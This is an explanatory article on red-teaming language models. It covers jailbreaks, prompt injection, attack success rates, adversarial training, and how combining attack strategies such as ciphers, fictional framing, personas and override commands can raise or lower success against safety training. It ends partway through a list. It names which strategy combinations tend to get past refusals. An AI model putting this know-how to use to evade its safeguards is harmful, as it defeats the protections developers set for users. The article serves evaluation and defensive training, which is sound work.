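# Beam search over combinations of attack strategies in red-teaming and adversarial training

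## Red-teaming, attack strategies and adversarial training

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose, usually on behalf of its developer, to find its failures before somebody else does. Red-teamers keep lists of simple tricks that each make a model misbehave some of the time, such as rewording a request or writing it in code. An attacker can also combine several tricks in one request, which sometimes works where each trick alone fails. Beam search is one way to find good combinations. It keeps the few best found so far and extends each by one more trick. Developers use the resulting attacks to measure how well a model resists attack, and for adversarial training, which means training the model on those attacks so that it resists better.

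### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Research on such attacks began with classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the classifier misclassifies it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the standard illustration, in which a neural network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too faint for a person to notice.

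The picture comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also introduced a fast method for making more. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. The attacker then changes every pixel by the same tiny amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. For the panda, ε was about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The method works because networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so the effects of many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. On handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

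Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Here, a model fails when it helps anyway, even if its answer is accurate. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic response to such a request by submitting a modified version of it.

Attacks on prompts differ from attacks on images in two ways. An attacker who alters a photograph has to keep the change small for the test to be meaningful, whereas an attacker who alters a prompt may rewrite it completely as long as the target still answers the original question. Many jailbreaks are also worth listing because they are reusable, with the same role-play frame or encoding able to wrap thousands of different requests.

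In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) use the term in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a third party attacks the user. For example, a reviewer could hide an instruction to call a product excellent in a product review, and an assistant summarising the reviews might obey it. Such attacks can work because instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. They call the review example an indirect prompt injection, and they also recognise a direct kind, in which the user overrides instructions from the application's designer.

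### Strategies, judges and the attack success rate

A base strategy is an elementary way of changing or framing an input to make a model more likely to fail. A combination, or composed attack, uses two or more base strategies on the same input. Most known base strategies for language models fall into two families that Wei and colleagues described, and NIST's taxonomy uses the same division.

The first family exploits competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and the attacker writes instructions that the model can follow only by giving up some safety. For example, the attacker may tell it to play a character or to avoid the phrases it normally uses to refuse. The second family exploits what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation. A model gains many abilities from its initial training on a huge body of text, including reading simple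 ciphers and minor languages, but its safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs. The model may therefore be able to read a request written in a cipher without having been trained to refuse it.

Automated red-teaming usually involves a target model, an attacker model and a judge. The attacker is a language model that writes prompts to attack the target, for example from a description of the strategies to use. The judge, which may be a language model, a smaller classifier or a person, reads the target's response and decides whether it is a real failure.

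The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack makes the target fail according to the judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark for automated red-teaming, write it as an average. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the target's response to the $i$-th of $N$ attacked requests and $c(r_i)$ is 1 if the judge counts it as a failure and 0 otherwise. If a red-teamer applies one combination to 50 requests and the judge marks 12 responses as failures, the rate is 12/50, or 24%. A stricter judge might throw out three of the twelve because the target agreed to help and then wrote nothing of use. The same attack on the same responses then scores 18%.

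Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* that some researchers decide whether an attack succeeded by looking for stock phrases in the response, such as an apology, while others ask a language model to decide. Mazeika and colleagues found that with phrase matching, the measured success rate could change by up to 30% depending only on how long a response they let the target write. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the judge and the settings match.

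Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as in the panda example. A black-box attacker sends inputs and sees only the outputs, which may include the probabilities the model assigned to its words but are often just the finished text. Gradients are a much smaller advantage for text than for images, because a word can't be changed by a small ε, only replaced with another word. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and these attacks can also take many queries. GCG, a well-known method, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A search over strategies needs only the target's responses and a judge, so it runs the same way on a model behind a commercial interface as on one whose weights are public.

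### Adversarial training and the trouble with weak attackers

Goodfellow and colleagues were already training a handwritten-digit classifier on their own attacks in 2014. They weighted clean and attacked digits equally and kept regenerating the attacks against the current network. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the general aim as a formula that the field still uses:

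$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L_{\theta}(x+\delta;\, y)\Big].$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, and $x$ and $y$ are an input and its correct label, drawn together from the data. $L_{\theta}$ is the loss of a model with those weights, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that move no pixel by more than ε. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most. The average of the resulting loss over all inputs is the model's adversarial loss, and the trainer looks for the weights that minimize it.

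The change need not be an addition to pixels. Writing $a(x)$ for the input after an attack $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of allowed attacks, the same objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; L_{\theta}(a(x);\, y)\Big].$$

For a language model, $x$ might be a harmful request, $a$ a combination of strategies and $y$ a refusal. If a trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the loss close to zero, no attack in $\mathcal{A}$ would work on those inputs, though attacks outside $\mathcal{A}$ still might.

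In practice, nobody solves the inner problem exactly for a large network. The trainer runs some attack and uses the loss it reaches, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall during training because the model has become robust, or because the attack has stopped working well on this model while better attacks work about as well as before.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found a network doing the second. They tested an Inception v3 image classifier that earlier researchers had trained against a one-step gradient attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under that attack, the trained network had an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary copy. Both had an error rate of 22.0% on unaltered photographs, so the training seemed to have nearly solved the problem. Tramèr and colleagues then added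 a small random step before computing the gradient, keeping the total size of the change the same. Error rates rose to 64.8% for the trained network and 80.0% for the ordinary one, reducing the apparent gain from 43 percentage points to about 15.

This happened because the trained network's loss had become sharply curved close to each image. The gradient at the image itself therefore gave the attacker a poor direction, and a small random step away from the image was enough to avoid the problem. Training had weakened the attack but made the network only somewhat harder to fool.

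Mądry and colleagues found a related failure. When large changes to the input were allowed, networks they trained on one-step attacks had no robustness to an attacker who took many small steps. They responded by using many-step attacks during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network trained this way classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a classifier still labels correctly, was 45.8% under a strong 20-step attack.

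Developers of language models have often trained on a fixed collection of known attacks, which is an even weaker inner attacker because it does not react to the model at all. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences of several kinds and adapted their attacks to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to withstand prompt injections, let through 2% of a benchmark's ready-made attacks and 96% of those from an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose the attack they thought most promising for each defence, so their results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort a casual attacker would need to break them.

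The automated search also missed some successful attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time. Withstanding an automated search is therefore necessary to show that a model is robust, but not sufficient.

### Why red-teamers combine strategies

A stronger inner attacker for language models could come from inventing new base strategies or from making better use of the ones on the list, and there was early evidence that the second approach works. In 2023 Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models, using 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own red-teaming, and labelled every response by hand. Their first combination used three base strategies: dictating how the answer should begin, ruling out the usual wording of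 a refusal, and encoding the request. The other two combinations added further strategies.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated opening alone | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal wording ruled out, alone | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding alone | 34% | 38% |
| First combination (these three) | 56% | 66% |
| Second combination (one more strategy) | 69% | 84% |
| Third combination (further strategies) | 94% | 81% |

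Every combination beat each of its three original parts on both models. The two largest combinations also succeeded on 86% to 93% of 317 further requests that Wei and colleagues had not looked at while designing the attacks. The sample of 32 is small (each request changes the success rate by about three percentage points), and the researchers picked the combinations by hand, so the result shows that good combinations existed but not how common they were. Both models are also long out of date.

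One plausible reason for the effect is that safety training doesn't generalize far beyond its examples. Developers add known attacks to the training data, and the model learns to refuse them and similar attacks. Claude v1.3 seems to have been trained this way against harmful role-play, since every role-play attack in the study failed completely on it while other attacks succeeded. An input that combines several strategies is less similar to anything in the training data than an input that uses one. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes as its working hypothesis that techniques a model withstands individually can still succeed in combination.

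More strategies are not always better, though. On Claude v1.3, the largest combination did worse than the second-largest by one request. On the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combinations did not work at all, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the model's inability to follow such complex inputs. Each added strategy is another chance for the target to lose track of the request, so a red-teamer has to find out which strategies work together on a given target.

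Wei and colleagues wrote that there can be "combinatorially many" such combinations. A pool of $K = 20$ base strategies, combined up to $C = 3$ at a time without repeats, gives 20 single strategies, 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples, or 7,240 candidates in total. Order counts because encoding a translated request differs from translating an encoded one. Allowing up to five strategies raises the total to 1,984,000. Doubling the pool to 40 then multiplies it by about 41, to roughly 81 million.

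Each candidate also needs to be tested on many requests, because a single request gives a very poor estimate of its success rate. With 50 requests per candidate, testing combinations of up to five strategies from the pool of 20 would require 99.2 million responses from the target and as many verdicts from the judge. At one response per second, testing a single version of one model would take a little over three years.

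## How attack strategies are represented and combined

A jailbreak replaces a prompt $P$ with a modified prompt $P'$. Each base strategy that the search combines is a map from prompts to prompts. It takes any request and returns a text that ideally still makes the same request.

Wei and colleagues let the attacker choose $P'$ after seeing the target's responses to earlier variants. A map fixed in advance can't depend on those responses, so the search that picks the maps has to adapt to them.

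### Fixed and random strategies

Some strategies are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Examples include writing a text backwards and pasting a request into a fixed template. All 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) are deterministic. Each uses a template, 19 add a cipher, and none needs a language model to apply it, even though some combine several strategies.

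Other strategies are random. When a language model does the rewriting, as in paraphrasing, two runs on one request usually give two different prompts. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, built twelve strategies like this, each a call to a language model with its own instructions. They write the new prompt $p'$ as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$p' \sim M(p;\theta).$$

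Here $p$ is the original request and $M(p;\theta)$ is the distribution over rewrites. The settings $\theta$ include the instructions, the language model, and its sampling temperature, which controls how much the wording varies. A deterministic strategy is the special case in which one output has probability 1.

Whether a strategy is random or deterministic can depend on a setting. For example, deleting each letter with probability 0.1 is random, but if the red-teamer fixes the seed of the random number generator, the program deletes the same letters every time.

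### Applying strategies in sequence

The simplest way to combine strategies is to feed the output of one into the next. With two strategies,

$$p_2 = M_2(M_1(p)).$$

In mathematics, applying $M_1$ and then $M_2$ is called composition and written $M_2 \circ M_1$, with the first map on the right, as in *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026). Papers on attacks don't always follow this convention. Bugnot and colleagues, for example, write $M_1 \circ M_2$ for the same chain. A longer chain starts from $p_0 = p$ and applies each strategy in turn, so that $p_i = M_i(p_{i-1})$.

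Composition is associative, so $f \circ (g \circ h)$ and $(f \circ g) \circ h$ are the same map. A red-teamer who has saved the output of a two-step chain can therefore apply a third strategy to it without starting again from the original request.

If the strategies are random, the chain is random too. Assuming that each step draws independently, the probability of ending at a particular prompt is a sum over everything that the first step might have produced:

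$$\Pr(p_2 \mid p) = \sum_{p_1} \Pr(p_1 \mid p)\,\Pr(p_2 \mid p_1).$$

Suppose a paraphraser turns "big dog" into "large dog" 70% of the time and "huge dog" 30% of the time. A French translator then turns "large dog" into "grand chien" with probability 0.9 and "huge dog" into "grand chien" with probability 0.2. The chain produces "grand chien" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. So a combination of random strategies can produce different prompts from the same request, and one may succeed where another fails.

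### When order matters

Two transformations commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. A harmless example is reversing a word and shifting each of its letters one place forward in the alphabet. Reversing "garden" gives "nedrag", and shifting that gives "ofesbh". Shifting first gives "hbsefo", and reversing that also gives "ofesbh". The order makes no difference because reversal only moves the letters, and the shift changes each letter the same way wherever it is in the word.

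If the reversal is replaced with a transformation that doubles every vowel, the order affects the result. Doubling first turns "garden" into "gaardeen", which shifts to "hbbseffo". Shifting first gives "hbsefo", and doubling its vowels, e and o, gives "hbseefoo". The results differ because the shift changes which letters are vowels, and therefore which letters are doubled.

Order can also make a step useless. Base64, a standard encoding, turns a short text into one unbroken string of letters, digits and symbols. A step that reverses the order of words does nothing to such a string, because it has no words left to reorder. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, whose method draws chains at random from 20 text transformations, therefore puts encodings like Base64 after any word-level steps. Wrappers such as JSON, a structured data format, always come last. (A letter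 shift applied after the wrapper would scramble the wrapper along with its contents.)

Strategies that rely on a language model have the same problem, but less predictably. Bugnot and colleagues define their strategies on plain English requests, but the second strategy in a chain receives the first one's output, which may be in cipher. Two functions compose only if the second accepts every output of the first. A language model accepts any text, so the chain always runs, but the model may not carry out the strategy as intended.

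Bugnot and colleagues ran all 132 ordered pairs of their twelve strategies on 520 requests to see how often both strategies survived. Language-model classifiers checked each finished prompt for traces of both. In the runs for one of the three target models, the median pair kept traces of both strategies on only 134 requests. Most chains that began by scrambling characters never kept both, while pairs with a strategy that adds misleading claims to the prompt kept both on about 420 requests on average. The classifiers agreed with hand labels about 92% of the time, so small differences between pairs mean little, but the gap between zero and 420 is too large to be classifier error.

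### Decoding a sequence

A deterministic transformation is invertible if no two inputs give the same output, because the input can then be recovered from the output. Reversal and letter shifts are invertible, but deleting the vowels is not, since "garden" and "guardian" both become "grdn".

To decode a chain of invertible steps, undo the last step first:

$$(f_3 \circ f_2 \circ f_1)^{-1} = f_1^{-1} \circ f_2^{-1} \circ f_3^{-1}.$$

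The string "hbbseffo" was made by doubling the vowels and then shifting the letters. To decode it, the decoder shifts each letter back to get "gaardeen" and then reduces each doubled vowel to one, giving "garden". Undoing the doubling first fails because "hbbseffo" has no doubled vowels.

Huang requires every transformation to be deterministic and invertible, apart from slight losses such as letter case. A program can then encode the request and, if the target answers in the same code, decode the answer without manual correction. Paraphrases don't meet this requirement because many sentences can share the same paraphrase, so the original can't be recovered from it.

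### Writing a combination as a program

A chain can also be written as a short program. For example, `shift(double_vowels(text), by=1)` fully describes the two-step example above, including the order of the steps and the size of the shift. Replacing `by=1` with `by=2` gives a different combination.

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small programming language for attacks, built on Python. Each building block is a function that takes text and returns text, often with adjustable parameters such as the language to translate into or the probability of deleting a character. Some blocks follow fixed rules, while others call a language model.

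The program is separate from the request, so it can run on any test set, and another laboratory can rerun it exactly, except for the steps that call a language model. Software can also edit programs, for example by swapping a block or changing a number, so they suit automated search.

### Blending strategies into one prompt

A red-teamer can describe several strategies to an attacker model and ask for a single prompt that uses them all, instead of running the strategies one after another. *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025) gives its attacker model a list of short strategy descriptions, such as an instruction to add three sentences at the beginning of the prompt. The attacker model chooses which strategies to use and usually combines several. AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated attack system, also guides its attacker model with a library of strategies.

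*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) has a similar arrangement, except that the system draws the strategies at random. If $T = \{t_1, \dots, t_n\}$ is the chosen subset of the pool and $p$ is the request, the new prompt is a draw

$$p' \sim M_{\text{attack}}(\,\cdot \mid p;\, T).$$

$T$ is a set, so the formula doesn't specify an order. The attacker model still receives the descriptions in some order, which can affect its output, but that order comes only from the prompt's formatting and doesn't represent a sequence of steps.

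Blending avoids some of the failures of chains. The attacker model receives the plain request and all the strategies together, so it can fit them to one another, whereas the second step of a chain has to work with the first step's output. Blending gives less control, however, because the attacker model may leave out a strategy or drift away from the original request. Xiong and colleagues therefore compare each new prompt with the request, and WildTeaming discards off-topic prompts.

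The attacker model may also refuse the task, which cannot happen with a fixed template. The attacker model that Xiong and colleagues used refused 16 of 400 requests in a test on HarmBench, the benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues.

### The roles strategies play

Wei and colleagues grouped strategies by why they work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also sorts attacks by mechanism, into four families, eight categories and 17 finer types, and gives each attack one label for its dominant mechanism. This suits a catalogue but is little help in predicting which strategies will fit together in one prompt.

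Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, sort strategies by function. A core strategy carries the request and can run as an attack by itself. An augmentation adds context around the request, such as a persona for the target. A transformation changes how the content appears, for example by encoding it or turning text into an image. Timm and colleagues also use follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the target's first response.

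With a harmless request for a bread recipe, the core strategy might be a letter in which one baker asks another for the recipe. An augmentation could introduce the target as a cookery teacher, and a transformation could shift every character one place in the alphabet. All three can be combined in one prompt because each has a different function.

Two strategies with the same job are more likely to get in each other's way:

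- Two core strategies each need to carry the request. If one puts it in a letter and the other in an exam question, the prompt either asks twice or nests one scene inside the other, and the target may answer only the outer one.
- Two augmentations can often sit side by side, but not if they contradict each other, as when one asks for a single sentence and the other for a long essay.
- Two transformations act on the same text, so one may undo or garble the other.

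Strategies with different purposes can also conflict. Bugnot and colleagues attribute incompatible pairs to overlapping formats, lost meaning and one strategy overwriting another. They give encryption followed by paraphrasing as an example. This pair probably conflicts because the paraphraser either decodes the text, which removes the cipher, or can't decode it and so can't preserve its meaning.

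Researchers disagree about how strict the rules for combining transformations should be. Timm and colleagues allow at most one per prompt, because chained transformations tend to produce prompts that the target can't read. Huang chains them, but each prompt explains the code to the target step by step, which probably makes longer chains readable. Whether two transformations conflict therefore depends partly on how much the rest of the prompt helps the target read them.

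When each role has a fixed place in the prompt, the red-teamer can specify a combination by choosing a core strategy, a set of augmentations and an optional transformation, without choosing their order. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) goes further and describes every attack as one choice from each of eight slots, so an attack cannot combine two options from the same slot. The slots include role identity, expression style and contextual setting.

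### Counting the combinations

Let $K$ be the number of base strategies in the pool and $N$ the number in one combination. (In the formula for the attack success rate, $N$ was the number of requests.) The number of possible combinations depends on whether order matters and whether a strategy can be repeated.

| Kind of combination | Formula | 12 strategies, 2 at a time | 12 strategies, 3 at a time |
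|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, repeats allowed | $K^N$ | 144 | 1,728 |
| Ordered, no repeats | $K!/(K-N)!$ | 132 | 1,320 |
| Set, no repeats | $\binom{K}{N}$ | 66 | 220 |

Bugnot and colleagues tested the 132 ordered pairs. They stopped at two steps because of the cost of longer chains; three steps would have meant ten times as many combinations. Treating combinations as sets divides the ordered count by $N!$, the number of ways to arrange $N$ strategies, which is 2 for pairs and 6 for triples.

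With a large pool of strategies, even the number of pairs is unmanageable. WildTeaming collected strategies from real conversations with chatbots and grouped them into 5,688 distinct clusters, which form about 16 million pairs. The user-written attacks in the collection contained just over six strategies on average, and the pool has about $4.7 \times 10^{19}$ sets of six.

Limiting how many strategies of each role a prompt can use reduces the number of combinations. Suppose there are 12 strategies: four core strategies, five augmentations and three transformations. If a prompt uses one core strategy, any selection of augmentations and at most one transformation, there are $4 \times 2^5 \times 4 = 512$ combinations, compared with 4,095 non-empty sets without these rules. With slots, the number of combinations is the product of the number of options in each slot, so eight slots with three options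 each give $3^8 = 6{,}561$ attacks.

These formulas count recipes, and different recipes can produce the same prompt. Reversing and shifting text gives the same result in either order, reversing twice restores the original text, and a shift by one followed by a shift by two equals a shift by three. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which trains language models on harmless chains of text functions, deals with this by removing functions that duplicate another. It also keeps only chains in which every function changes the final answer. Its 21 remaining functions give $21^2 = 441$ ordered pairs, including pairs that use the same function twice.

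Adjustable parameters increase the number of combinations further. If every strategy has $m$ settings, each combination of $N$ strategies comes in $m^N$ versions. With five settings each, the 132 ordered pairs become 3,300 and the 1,320 ordered triples become 165,000. A letter shift has 25 useful settings, and a deletion probability can take any value between 0 and 1, although 0.10 and 0.11 will usually have much the same effect. In the language by Doumbouya and colleagues, one building block takes a whole Python function as its parameter, so the number of possible attacks is unlimited.

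## When a combination is stronger than its parts

A combination shows synergy when it succeeds more often than each of its parts does alone. The parts interfere when adding one makes the attack succeed less often. The three combinations that Wei and colleagues picked by hand all showed synergy. Bugnot and colleagues tested every ordered pair of their twelve strategies to measure how common synergy is when pairs aren't picked by hand.

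### A test of all 132 pairs

The targets were DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, the researchers ran each strategy alone on the same 520 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They counted a response as a success only if one classifier labelled it unsafe and another labelled it as fulfilling the original request.

A pair had to meet two criteria. The first is persistence: both transformations must leave recognisable traces in the final prompt. The second is that the pair must beat each part alone. For strategy $A$ followed by strategy $B$,

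$$\text{ASR}(A \text{ then } B \mid \text{both persist}) > \max\{\text{ASR}(A),\, \text{ASR}(B)\}.$$

The left side covers only the requests on which both strategies persisted. Without that condition, a pair could pass even if one strategy had not persisted and the other alone had produced the result.

Most of the strategies were weak on their own. The exception was fictional framing, which sets the request inside a story.

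| Success rate of single strategies | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Average of the other eleven | 7.3% | 9.8% | 3.4% |

Depending on the target, only 5% to 14% of the pairs (roughly 7 to 18 out of 132) met both criteria. No pair beat both of its parts on all three models. For instance, some chains that ended with a set of worked examples passed on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4. A red-teamer therefore can't assume that the good pairs for one model will work on another.

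### Why format changes destroy what comes after them

Persistence depended mostly on whether a strategy changed the text's format or framing. When scrambling or encryption came first, the second strategy had to work on text that was hard to read, and one of the two was often lost. Framing changes, such as adding misleading claims or a faulty argument, usually left both strategies recognisable.

For example, if the first strategy adds a paragraph about a baker to a request for a bread recipe, the second receives readable English that still contains the request. It can then translate or reword the whole text, which keeps the baker in it. A format change is also easier to apply last, because a cipher can encrypt any text.

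Persistence doesn't guarantee success. Bugnot and colleagues paired a command to ignore earlier instructions with several changes of format or wording. Both strategies persisted on an average of 338 of the 520 requests, but only 0.76% of those attacks succeeded. The partner strategies alone had averaged about 5% across the three models, so adding the command seems to have made them less effective. One likely reason is that the command is a well-known attack, and a model that has learned to refuse it may refuse any prompt that contains it.

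### Comparing a pair with the wrong part

Fictional framing also shows how easily a pair can look better than it is. When fictional framing came second in a chain, the pair usually did much better than the weak strategy that came first, but it did worse than fictional framing alone.

Suppose a weak strategy succeeds 10% of the time, fictional framing 63%, and the two together 45%. The pair beats the weak strategy by 35 percentage points but falls 18 points short of fictional framing alone, so an attacker would do better to drop the weak strategy. Putting fictional framing first generally didn't help either.

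One of the paper's tables is easy to misread in this way. It lists chains that begin with misleading claims and marks the one ending in fictional framing as a gain on all three models. That gain must be relative to misleading claims alone, because no pair beat both of its parts on all three models.

Even when combining two strategies in one prompt works better than either strategy alone, an attacker may do better by sending two prompts with one strategy in each. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers who test an attack in several variants should report union coverage (the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds) alongside the best and average success rates.

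If two strategies each succeed on 10 of 50 requests, their union coverage (the share of requests on which at least one succeeds) is between 20%, if they succeed on the same ten, and 40%, if they have none in common. A pair that succeeds on 30% of requests beats both parts, but it may still do worse than trying them separately. Different strategies often succeed on different requests. When Huang pooled the successes of 20 single text transformations, the pooled rate was well above that of the best single transformation on every model tested. Bugnot and colleagues did not compare their pairs with union coverage, so some of their synergistic pairs may fail this stricter test.

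### How much weight the 5% to 14% can bear

The researchers dropped every pair that persisted on fewer requests than the median pair for that target, to avoid judging pairs on only a few cases. This was sensible, because when a pair persists on only eight requests, each response changes its success rate by 12.5 points. But the filter removed about half of the pairs, and the paper's formula still divides by all 132. Among the pairs the researchers judged, the synergistic share was therefore about twice the reported share, or roughly 10% to 28%.

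The comparison is also a little uneven, because each pair's score comes only from the requests on which both strategies persisted, while each strategy's own score comes from all 520. A pair will look stronger than it is if its strategies tend to persist on requests that are easier to attack, and weaker if they tend to persist on harder ones.

A pair counted as synergistic if it beat the better of its parts by any margin. With 150 requests and a success rate of 15%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so some pairs probably passed by luck and others narrowly missed.

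The three target models are now old, and the researchers chose them partly because weak strategies sometimes worked on them. The researchers tested only chains of two strategies and did not adjust any pair based on the target's responses. They describe the result as a lower bound on the threat, since an attacker who adapts could do better. The percentage could be quite different on a current model, but the finding that most unselected pairs don't help is less likely to depend on these details.

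### Taking working attacks apart

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, started from complete attacks and removed components. They wrote four role-play wrappers, each made of a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested all eight ways of including or omitting these three components, using 457 harmful requests. The table shows averages over the four wrappers and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

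| Components around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

On average, every pair scored well above both of its parts. Used alone, the persona and the scenario each added about 4 or 5 points to the plain request, but together they added almost 37.

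A common way to measure this is the interaction, which compares a pair with what its parts would achieve if their effects simply added up. If $s_0$ is the success rate of the plain request, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rates with one component, and $s_{AB}$ is the rate with both, then

$$I = s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_0.$$

For the persona and the scenario, the interaction $I$ is 50.5 − 17.7 − 19.3 + 13.9 = 27.4 points. A positive interaction means each component adds more when the other is present.

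The interaction also depends on what else is in the prompt. After adding a fourth model, Chowdhury and colleagues measured an interaction between the scenario and the instructions of +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 points with it. Part of this drop is probably a ceiling effect, because attacks with the persona and one other component already succeeded about half the time, leaving less room for the last component to add its full effect.

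The evaluation marked 9,302 of its 58,496 responses as uncertain, which makes these figures less reliable. If every uncertain or ambiguous label were wrong in the least favourable direction, the +35.0 would become −10.2. The simpler claim that scenario and instructions together beat either one alone would still hold in that worst case, by 9.9 points over the instructions alone and 17.9 over the scenario alone.

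Synergy was typical in this study but uncommon among the 132 chained pairs, for at least two reasons. The components here are fixed blocks of text placed side by side, so both always remain intact. The researchers also wrote them to fit the same scene, drawing on jailbreaks already known to work. Three pairs chosen this way are weak evidence of how often two strategies taken from a long list will work well together.

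### Interference without garbling

Two strategies can interfere with each other even when both remain in the prompt. *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion strategies based on human cognitive biases, such as deference to authority. An attacker model wrote one or two of these strategies into each prompt in a single step, so the second could not overwrite the first. Some pairs still did worse than single biases, while others did better. The researchers attribute the losses to redundancy or conflict between the two biases.

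Adding a strategy can also weaken one that already works well. Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models with a strategy that disguises a request as a gap in a data set. In English, the disguise succeeded on 80% to 100% of requests, depending on the model and on which of two sets of 30 requests was used. Also demanding the answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic lowered the success rate in 11 of 12 conditions, even though safety training is often weaker outside English. The largest drop was from 100% to 33%.

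Addagada suggests two explanations. The first is that the disguise had already overcome most refusals, so exploiting weaker safety training in other languages could add little. The second is that the models answered more vaguely in those languages, and the judge required specific answers. On one set of requests, the stronger model often ignored the language instruction and replied in English, and the instruction seems to have made it more likely to refuse.

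An attack that already succeeds 90% of the time has much more room to fall than to rise, so the small drops in this study don't mean much. The 12 conditions also reuse the same requests, so the 11 out of 12 result is weaker evidence than it seems. But a high starting success rate can't explain the stronger model's drops of 38 to 67 points on requests about financial crime. The same pattern appeared in a smaller repeat of the experiment scored by a second judge from a different developer.

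### Why searched attacks with more parts succeed more often

Doumbouya and colleagues found that success generally rose with the number of parts among 10,460 attacks produced by automated search, which is surprising if most combinations don't help. Selection probably explains this. The search used attacks that scored above average as examples for writing later ones, so good combinations led to many more attacks than bad ones did. The test of all 132 pairs, by contrast, gave every pair the same weight.

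A made-up example shows that both results can hold at once. Suppose each strategy succeeds 10% of the time on its own. Nine out of ten pairs succeed 5% of the time, and the other one in ten succeeds 40% of the time. The average pair then succeeds 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5% of the time, which is worse than a single strategy. But a search that discards every pair scoring below 10% keeps only the pairs that succeed 40% of the time, four times as often as a single strategy.

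If this explanation is right, random combinations should do no better on average than single strategies. Huang provides some evidence for this. He found that trying 25 random chains on each request gave results similar to trying 20 single transformations, and concluded that a random chain may be about as effective as a single transformation. The comparison is indirect, because a best-of-25 score can be high even when each attempt is weak. If attempts were independent and every request equally hard, a 7% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach the 83.8% he measured on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

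Systems that are free to choose their own strategies also tend to be selective:

- The attack agent built by Xiong and colleagues chose one particular strategy on its own 12% of the time, more often than any single combination. The most common pair accounted for 9.8% of its choices, and the most common triple for 5.7%.
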